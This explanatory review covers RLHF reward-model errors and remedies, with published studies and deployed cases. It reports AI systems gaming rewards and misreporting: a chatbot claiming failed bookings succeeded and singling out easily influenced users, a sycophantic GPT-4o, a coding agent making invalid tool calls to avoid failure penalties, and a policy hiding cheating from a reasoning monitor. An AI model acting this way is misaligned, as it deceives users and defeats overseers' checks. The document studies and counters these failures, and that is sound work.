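The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so less effort doesn't explain the change. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the policy was trained.

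If people comparing answers made errors at rates like the programmers', a contrary label would have lowered the 90% in the Bayes example to 80% before training and to only 88% after it. More seriously, many of these mistakes would produce no contradicted pair to find, because the person and the reward model would both approve the wrong answer.

### A failed replication

Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 for training. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it, and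 a policy trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly.

The critics reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward. They restored the passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they removed most of the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the choice of model or prompt also affected the outcome.

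The original researchers defend the set-up in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique. They argue that cutting long inputs is common in widely used training software, and that a reward model without the passage represents people who have no time to check one. They still regard the effect as unintended.

The critique covers one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. It found smaller faults in the programming experiment, where training had cut about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics doubt that these faults explain most of that result. People did accept more wrong outputs from the policies Wen and colleagues trained. It is unclear how often sounder training would produce such policies. The risk is probably greatest where the policy can't produce the correct answer and the reward model can't check it.

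### Users who approve of harmful answers

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on the approval of users, rather than paid labellers, can go wrong. With ChatGPT, for example, user ratings favoured flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot in rounds on thumbs up and thumbs down from language models playing the users, who talked over personal problems, booked travel, asked for advice on a risky choice, or discussed politics.

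The chatbot had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in almost all cases. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users' harmful plans and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, because the simulated users gave such answers high ratings that were sincere but mistaken. Some users couldn't see that a booking had failed, so they had no reason to object. Others got what they wanted in the moment and would have been harmed only later.

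The researchers then made only some users in the first setting easy to influence. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved badly only with them. A random check of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of missing them all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

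Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the chatbot's test scores, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it began to talk users out of booking instead.

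No real users took part, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. The results show that a small group's mistaken approval can be enough to teach a policy harmful behaviour, but not how many real users would give such approval.

### More labels, better labellers and more time

Majority voting is the simplest protection against mistakes. If each labeller errs independently a quarter of the time, the majority of three is wrong 16% of the time and the majority of five 10%. This improvement depends on the errors being independent. If the labellers all misjudge the same quarter of the pairs, the majority is wrong on that quarter however many people vote. Voting also overrules people with minority tastes as if they had made mistakes, so a developer who collects several labels for each pair has reason to keep them all.

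Discarding close or disputed pairs takes less work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where someone had judged one answer much better. This filtering gives cleaner labels but removes the hard cases, which become more common as the policy improves.

Expertise helps when a judgment depends on facts, but it gives no special authority on matters of taste. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used specialists for its science, programming and foreign-language samples, which make up just over half the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) warns that ordinary annotators may lack the knowledge to judge some mathematics and code. It also compared ways of relabelling a verified set, and found that people guiding a language model, with similar examples to consult, matched the verified labels better than people or the language model alone. Those verified labels also came from people, so the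 test can't reveal errors that the verifiers shared.

More time should help with long material. In the 2024 experiment, evaluators had three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, while the correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so we can't tell from their results how much extra time would have helped. Tools did not fully solve the problem, since the programmers could run their own tests and still accepted almost half of the wrong programs. Correcting the training reward worked better. Policies trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when their answers were wrong.

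### A learning rule that tolerates false labels

Some methods limit the damage from mistaken labels. One approach trains a second model to filter out suspicious labels. Another blends pairs of labels, which can spread the false ones through the data. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need to identify which labels are false.

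The method starts with every reward function that a given neural network could represent, and uses labels to rule some out. If it applied the labels strictly, a label for A over B would rule out every function that scores B higher, and one false label would eliminate the true reward for good. The method therefore collects labels in batches of N and keeps every function that agrees with at least (1 − γ)N of the labels in each batch, rounded down. The number γ is the largest share of false labels that the developer expects in any batch.

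Suppose a batch has three labels, the third is false, and γ is 1/3, so a function needs two votes to survive.

| Reward function | Label 1 (true) | Label 2 (true) | Label 3 (false) | Votes | Strict rule | Tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | agrees | agrees | disagrees | 2 | removed | kept |
| Function P | agrees | agrees | agrees | 3 | kept | kept |
| Function Q | agrees | disagrees | agrees | 2 | removed | kept |
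| Function R | disagrees | disagrees | agrees | 1 | removed | removed |

The strict rule keeps only P, which is wrong. The tolerant rule keeps the true reward along with P and Q, and later batches can remove those two. Each label counts equally, however large the score gap it contradicts, but in Bradley–Terry training a false label has the most effect where the reward model was confidently right.

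No computer can list all the functions, so the method searches for 16 networks that pass every batch so far. It plans the robot's movements with their average score. It then requests labels for pairs of clips where at least 5 of the 16 networks favor each clip, so that any label counts against some of them.

The researchers compared the method with Bradley–Terry training on simulated control tasks, using a simulated labeller and reversing a fixed share of labels in each batch. The table gives the true reward, averaged over five runs.

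| Task | Planning with the true reward | Bradley–Terry, no false labels | Batch cutting, no false labels | Bradley–Terry, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

Tolerating false labels requires more labels, because each batch rules out less. For these tasks, the researchers used 500 to 1,000 labels when all were correct and 800 to 1,500 when a fifth were false. In a test on the walking task with 20% of labels false, setting γ, the assumed share of false labels, to 30% worked about as well as setting it to the correct value. Setting it to zero did much worse.

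The proof that the true reward survives requires that no batch contain more false labels than γ allows. The experiments came close to guaranteeing this by fixing the share of reversed labels in each batch, but real mistakes are less evenly spread. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being false, a batch of ten has a 32% chance of containing more than two false labels. With γ set to 20%, at least one of 100 such batches would almost certainly exceed the limit. The proof would then no longer guarantee that the true reward survives, though functions close to it might.

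Mistakes that people share are even harder to handle. If labellers consistently choose the longer of two answers, a function that rewards length gets every vote, and the true reward may fall below the threshold. The method can also fail when labellers are divided. If 60% of labels follow one preference and 40% follow the opposite one, neither group's reward is likely to get the 80% of votes required when γ is 20%, so the method may eliminate both.

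## Can another model find the reward model's errors?

A second model can find some of a reward model's errors while the policy is still training, and correcting for them has kept policies improving for longer in several experiments. But the second model may make the same mistakes as the reward model, and the policy may learn to exploit both.

Developers take that risk because people can't label as fast as a policy changes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling chatbot for 200 steps, with 512 replies at each step. A person comparing one pair of replies a minute would need more than four hours for each step and about 850 hours for the whole run.

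### A model in place of the labeller

The simplest solution is to let a reward model do the labelling. Dong, Xiong and colleagues did this in *RLHF Workflow* (2024) because academic and open-source groups usually can't afford a steady supply of human labels. They trained a reward model on public preference datasets and then left it unchanged. In each of three rounds, the current policy wrote 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a preference pair. They then trained the policy on all the pairs so far, using direct preference optimisation.

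People didn't judge the new answers during training, so the only human judgement in the labels was what the reward model had learned from the old datasets. Dong and colleagues suggest the method can still work because a model that judges answers usually generalises better than one that writes them. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, the final policy won 31.3% of comparisons, compared with 22.5% for a policy trained offline by the same algorithm and 10.2% for the starting policy.

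The loop also amplified the reward model's bias toward long answers. When the researchers subtracted 0.001 points per character from each score, the average answer became 42% shorter and the corrected win rate rose to 38.1%. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, which doesn't correct for length, the result fell from 29.1 to 22.1. When they labelled answers with a different reward model, whose scores were more strongly correlated with length, answers grew longer still and the win rate was only 20.7%, lower than the offline policy's. Fresh answers help little if a biased model labels them, because each round adds more pairs with the same bias.

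*Skywork-Reward-V2* keeps people in the process to find out where the reward model is wrong. Human annotators first verified a set of comparisons, using a search engine for factual claims and having a language model run any code. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons that language models had labelled, then tested it on the human-verified set. For every verified pair, they retrieved similar pairs from a large pool of unverified public comparisons. The number they retrieved depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice:

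- 8 pairs if p was 0.5 or less
- 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, if p was higher

A pair that the reward model got wrong therefore brought in eight similar pairs. A pair it got right brought in four if its confidence was 60%, and one if its confidence was 95%. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples, and the reward model trained on the labelled pairs. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

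In RLTHF, the reward model's own margins determined which pairs people saw, whereas here human labels reveal the model's errors, including confident ones, and language models label pairs in bulk. But the second stage, which covered tens of millions of pairs, had no human labelling. If the first-stage reward model was confident that a pair's existing label was right, the researchers kept that label without checking it again. A bias that survived the first stage could therefore survive the second.

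The final dataset contained 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on it averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The data probably account for most of the gap, because a 3-billion-parameter version built on the same Llama 3 family as the earlier model averaged 77.1%. The 8-billion-parameter model started from a different language model than the earlier one, which could explain some of its lead. These benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed comparisons, which doesn't reliably predict how well a policy will train.

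### Watching the policy while it trains

Baldo and colleagues corrected the reward model's scores during training without changing the reward model itself. Their method, Dynalize, uses a large language model, GLM 5.2, to look for suspicious patterns in the policy's output. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent responses, their scores, the penalties already in force, and whether training is making each response more or less likely. It can then add one penalty, written as a short description of a behaviour that the reward model seems to score highly for no good reason. The behaviour must appear in responses to at least two prompts.

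A smaller language model checks every new response against the current list, and the policy trains on

reward = score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

Suppose one counselling reply scores 1.3 and triggers two penalties, and another scores 0.8 and triggers none. After the penalties, their rewards are 0.3 and 0.8, so training now favours the second reply. A penalty stays on the list until none of the sampled responses triggers it.

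The behaviour may be harmless in a single response, such as starting a reply with "Okay". But when the policy was trained on the reward model alone, the share of replies that started this way rose from almost none to about 60%. In a second task, writing short stories, almost every story ended up containing "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The reward model for counselling had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the one for stories had learned from people's preferences between stories. No one judged responses during training. The researchers estimated true quality with an external benchmark for each task.

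| Task and reward | Reward model's score late in training | Best benchmark result | Final benchmark result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Stopping ordinary training early would not have worked as well as the penalties, because its best result was below the final result with penalties. The penalised policies also declined slightly after their best point, so some overoptimisation may remain.

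GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, so the gain could have reflected its own biases. To check this, the researchers had another language model, Kimi K3, grade the replies. The penalised policy still led at the end, by 4.06 to 3.54. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from one grader's bias, although a bias that language models share could still affect both results.

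Dynalize reads the responses themselves. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead examine the reward model's activations, the internal numbers it uses to compute a score. Two responses can have the same score but very different activations, so the activations may contain signs of reward hacking that the score doesn't show.

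The researchers trained a small neural network, the detector, to recognise those signs. Its examples of genuine quality were responses that people had preferred in the original comparisons, checked against a separate measure for each task. Its examples of exploitation came from a policy trained to score highly while avoiding detection. For each new response, the detector estimates the probability A that the response is genuine, and the policy trains on

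reward = score × A^γ,

where γ controls how severely the reward falls when the detector is suspicious. The best values were 2 for flattery and length and 3 for programming.

In one test, 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses had almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. The detector's estimates averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. With γ at 2, a response with A at 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, while one with A at 0.21 keeps 4%. GPT-4, which saw only the text, separated the groups less clearly, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

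The table shows results for policies based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Lower numbers are better, though very short summaries would also be a problem.

| Training | Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | Average summary length (tokens) | Cheats on programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
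| Reward model with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the exploitative responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward model with detector | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The policy trained with the detector was almost as helpful as the one trained on the reward model alone, and its programs passed slightly more of the unseen tests (38.4% compared with 37.1%). The comparison with the retrained reward model is the most informative, because both methods learned from the same exploitative responses. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference between them to timing. Retraining corrects the reward model once, before the policy trains on it, while the detector checks every response throughout training.

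The detector did less well on a broader measure of accuracy. Given one genuine and one exploitative response, it would give the genuine one the higher probability about 82% of the time, averaged over the three tasks. An imperfect detector is enough if it lowers the rewards for exploitative responses much more than those for good ones. But if γ is too large, mistakes about good responses begin to outweigh the benefit.

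### Inferring the reward from a finished policy

Sometimes a developer has a trained policy but not the reward model behind it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward from how training changed the policy's behaviour. The method takes responses to the same prompts from the policy before and after RLHF, then trains a network to pick out the new policy's response from a group that also contains four from the old policy. To do this well, the network has to give high scores to the kinds of response that training made more likely. In theory, these scores match the implicit reward described earlier, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

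The researchers checked this using policies trained on five known reward models. The inferred scores ranked responses much as the original scores did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. In 84% to 88% of response pairs, the same response had the higher score under both.

A further step uses a sparse autoencoder to split each inferred reward score into a sum of contributions from separate features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes a long list of activations using a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might respond to repetition and another to unnecessary warnings. The method then compares each feature's contributions on known examples of reward hacking with those on ordinary responses. It flags features that raise the reward on the hacked examples and whose average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above that on ordinary responses.

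The flagged features make up the exploited part of the reward, and the others make up the legitimate part. Suppose response A gets 1.2 points from legitimate features and 0.9 from flagged ones, while response B gets 1.5 and 0.1. A then has the higher total reward, 2.1 to 1.6, even though B has the higher legitimate reward.

| Reward used for retraining | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts added | 2.1 | 1.6 |
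| Legitimate part only | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Legitimate part minus flagged part | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Removing the flagged part reverses the ranking, and subtracting it widens B's lead. The policy then trains on the revised reward, with its current version as the reference for the KL penalty.

Subtracting the flagged part worked well in the experiments. In a test with a known gold reward, it raised that reward from 3.52 to 4.38 and reduced the gap between the proxy and gold rewards from 1.86 to 0.41. The strongest alternative, a method that tries to filter irrelevant information out of the reward model, reached a gold reward of 3.95. In another test, the policy had become too cautious and refused 23.4% of harmless requests. The subtraction cut this to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

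People still have to supply about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, far fewer than the comparisons needed to train a reward model. But someone has to know what the hacking looks like before the method can find the features behind it. The method also can't begin until the developer has trained a flawed policy. A developer could use Dynalize to discover unfamiliar behaviours during training and then use the affected responses as examples for *IR³*, though neither paper tests this combination.

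### Does the second model share the first one's blind spots?

A second model, like another member of an ensemble, is most useful when its errors are independent of the first one's, which can be hard to arrange. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 reward models on the original RewardBench leaderboard directly or indirectly shared a base model or had very similar training data. In Dong and colleagues' loop, the reward model had no independent check, and its length bias grew.

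Adversarial Reward Auditing reduces this risk by training the detector on deliberately exploitative responses. But its examples of good work are responses that people preferred. If labellers consistently chose confident answers over correct ones, the detector could learn to treat false confidence as genuine quality. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need a different remedy.

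The detector also works best on the kinds of exploitation it was trained on. When trained on flattery and tested on length, or the reverse, it ranked a genuine response above an exploitative one about three quarters of the time. When either the training task or the test task was programming, this fell to between 55% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. A new kind of exploit could therefore go largely unnoticed until the developer trained the detector on it.

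Dynalize doesn't need examples in advance, but it can find only what appears in the responses it samples. Suppose a bad habit appears in 1% of responses, independently of the prompt. The chance that a sample of 32 responses shows it for at least two prompts is only about 4%. Once the habit has spread to 20% of responses, the chance is over 99%. The method is therefore much better at stopping a habit from taking over than at preventing it. A fault that looks different every time, such as a plausible factual error, may never form a pattern that the language model can describe.

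### Can the policy exploit the second model too?

As with retraining, the policy may adapt to a corrected reward by finding new ways to score well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls this evaluator–policy co-adaptation. They argue that as developers improve an evaluator and the policy trains against it, the two often end up with the same blind spots. Their argument is part of a broader hypothesis about reward hacking, and the survey supports it with results from different settings, not with one experiment that follows the whole process.

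Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a model that monitored a policy's written reasoning detected cheating on programming tasks better than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the policy learned to keep signs of cheating out of its reasoning while it continued to cheat, which made the monitor less reliable.

Baldo and colleagues found that a repaired reward model can fail again. They paired responses that triggered their penalties with high-scoring, unpenalized responses to the same prompts. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the reward model's original 30,000 comparisons and retrained it. Its accuracy on a test set hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When a new policy was trained on it, the policy's score soon rose while its benchmark result fell, as before, but most of the habits were different. People had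 not judged the new pairs, so this doesn't show that fresh human comparisons would have failed the same way.

The penalties are harder to exploit for long because the list keeps changing, but the model that checks responses against the list could miss a reworded version of a bad habit. The researchers used the same model to measure how common the habits were at the end of training, so that measurement would miss the reworded version too. The external benchmarks are better evidence that the policy improved, because their results did not depend on that model's outputs.

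The detector in Adversarial Reward Auditing is more exposed in this respect, because it stays fixed once the main policy starts training. Beigi and colleagues expect it to hold up because it has already faced a policy trained to evade it. The low rates of flattery and cheating support this expectation for the length of training they tested, but don't show what would happen if training continued much longer or a more capable policy replaced the main one.

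### Updating the evaluator and the policy together

One response to co-adaptation is to keep changing the evaluator so the policy never trains for long against a fixed target. Wang and colleagues call this evaluator–policy co-evolution. It includes the repeated rounds of human comparison described earlier, but many recent versions replace the people with a language model. In some, a single model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own judgements. Others set up a contest in which the evaluator trains to resist whatever the current policy does.

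Co-evolution keeps the evaluator's training data up to date, but a model that judges its own answers may reinforce its existing biases. The survey cites experiments with one such system, URPO, in which rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable evaluator. Wang and colleagues conclude that the process still needs external human preference data.

An expert's judgement may affect more responses if they review general rules instead of individual responses. In the counselling experiment, Dynalize produced 20 penalties over a run of more than 100,000 replies. A psychologist could read 20 short descriptions in a few minutes and remove any penalties that would discourage good practice, although Baldo and colleagues did not try this. Experts might disagree about which to remove. Baldo and colleagues cite research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language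 models' responses, even with shared criteria.

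## What has happened when deployed systems were trained this way?

Deployed systems trained on users' reactions have usually received more of the reactions they were trained to get, and several have developed behaviours that their developers then had to remove. A product with millions of users generates feedback much faster than paid labellers can. Bai and colleagues updated their chatbot about once a week, and the company that makes the code editor Cursor has released retrained models every few hours. But a user's reaction carries less information than a labeller's choice. Users rate one response instead of comparing two, they may not have checked it, and most don't react at all.

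Most of what is known about these cases comes from the companies themselves. They choose which figures to publish, and they mostly explain failures publicly after users have noticed them, so the published cases can't show how often such training goes wrong. Companies also tend to change several things at once, so they can't be sure what caused the behavior unless they train a second model without the suspected cause.

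### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of past chats and used fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

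Adding a new reward signal can push a model toward flattery even if the primary signal stays the same. OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its signals, so this example uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user ratings scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the two signals are added with equal weight, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.2.

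| Weight on user ratings | Weight on primary signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With these scores, training starts to favour flattery once user ratings have more than about 36% of the weight.

Before the launch, human judgements of the update conflicted. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good. But some of its expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage, although sycophancy was against its own guidelines for the model. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

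*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is an outside account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about its sycophancy. OpenAI's account differs on how specific the warning was, since the company wrote that the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

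After the launch, many users agreed with the testers. One possible reason is that praise is pleasant in a single answer but becomes hard to believe when every idea gets it. OpenAI gave a similar first explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI launched the update over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was also one that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics,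 science and coding.

OpenAI said in what it called an early assessment that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that OpenAI's teams had traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations users liked. But Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites an OpenAI model designer who said the system message at launch also had unintended effects. Training the same update without the ratings would have helped separate these causes, but OpenAI has not published such a test. Three months after the episode, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had released no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

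OpenAI also changed how it approves launches. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even if the A/B tests look good. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. It still used return visits as one of its measures of success, and *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats them as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The sycophantic version had also done well on this measure, so return visits alone can't distinguish a useful chatbot from a flattering one.

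In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which it said was significantly less sycophantic. Some users found the new model cold. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-4o's remaining users protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model altogether in February 2026. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o each day. Their preference had lasted for months, so it was more than a hasty thumbs-up rating, but it doesn't show that the agreeable answers were good for them.

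### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test of training on users' approval. People using the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, or "Love Reaction", to a message. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. About one message in 1,000 gets a heart.

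The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a message will get a heart. They used a million messages, each with up to ten earlier turns of conversation, and included extra messages with hearts to bring these to 10% of the data. They trained the model with the usual cross-entropy loss on single messages instead of pairs.

A heart may reflect the user's mood or something earlier in the conversation, because no one compares two responses to the same message. To test how much this matters, the researchers took a public set of comparisons, kept only one response from each pair and trained a reward model to predict whether it had been preferred. On new comparisons, this model's accuracy was only 3% lower than that of one trained on whole pairs.

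The reward model for hearts was good at its task. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also correlated closely (0.95) with each version's effect on the rate of hearts in live tests.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. In a live test, the researchers randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

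| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rise in the rate of hearts | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% rise means about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is 19% to 37%, and for the moderate version it is 1% to 19%. These intervals are calculated as if every message were independent, but one user may send many messages, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

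Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version also began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Users often give a heart when they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart as the average message.

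In this case, the reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. The problem was using hearts to measure satisfaction, and predicting hearts more accurately would not have fixed it. Users also rarely give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

Han and colleagues found that lowering the weight on hearts effectively limited the hacking. The moderate version still used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, but they did not see it repeat goodbyes. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a response already has a high helpfulness score, but left this for future work.

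### Code assistants and the suggestions programmers keep

Code assistants can learn from whether programmers accept a suggestion and keep it. GitHub originally optimised Copilot, which completes code as people type, for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. For example, programmers might accept a five-character completion 60% of the time and a 300-character function 30% of the time. The short completion would have the higher acceptance rate, even though it would add an average of only three characters per suggestion, compared with 90 for the function.

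After programmers complained, GitHub began to optimise for the number of characters they accept and keep, among other measures. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then overcorrected and padded its completions with comments. The new measure may have contributed, since comments add characters. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments. It reports that programmers now accept and keep 20% more characters and the acceptance rate is 12% higher.

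Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a reward that also teaches a model when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and no suggestion earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show the suggestion only when p is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting the reactions to it takes between one and a half and two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to reject.

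Cursor Tab was meant to do less, but when Composer, Cursor's assistant for longer coding tasks, learned to do less, it was reward hacking. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases. The first involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the policy learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the policy has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

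In the second case, part of the reward depended on Composer's code edits. Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of editing, so it asked more questions and edited less. Cursor saw the rate of edits falling in its monitoring data and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in a live product than in a simulation, because real users object when the policy fails to help them. This is plausible for code that doesn't work, but users can only object to faults they recognise. Many of the people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its launch liked it, and in the experiments on misled evaluators, people accepted many wrong programs even after testing them. Cursor also reports some benefits from this training. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied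 replies fell by 3.13%.

Standard measures can also improve while users become less happy with a product. GitHub gives an example from another Copilot feature, which suggests the programmer's next edit. One release raised the acceptance rate by 10% and lowered the rate at which programmers hid suggestions by 17.5%, but it also showed 17.9% more suggestions, and programmers complained that there were too many. GitHub reduced the number of suggestions by 18.8% in the next release, and the acceptance rate rose by another 23.2%. Some programmers had wanted more suggestions, so no single setting would have satisfied everyone.

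### Goblins in ChatGPT

Sometimes an unwanted habit is harmless in any one answer and becomes obvious only over months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin", to the reward for a single optional feature. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits and found that it was using "goblin" 175% more often than before, usually in metaphors. This didn't seem serious at the time, but the habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

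The first clue was that ChatGPT mentioned goblins mostly to users who had chosen its "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, or almost 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with these words.

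Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks lead to more mentions of goblins. But the outputs that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. Training would have made the word more common whether the reward favored the word itself or the playfulness that came with it.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy instructions as in outputs with them. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because model-written answers were reused as examples for later training, and it found many creature words in the examples used for GPT-5.5.

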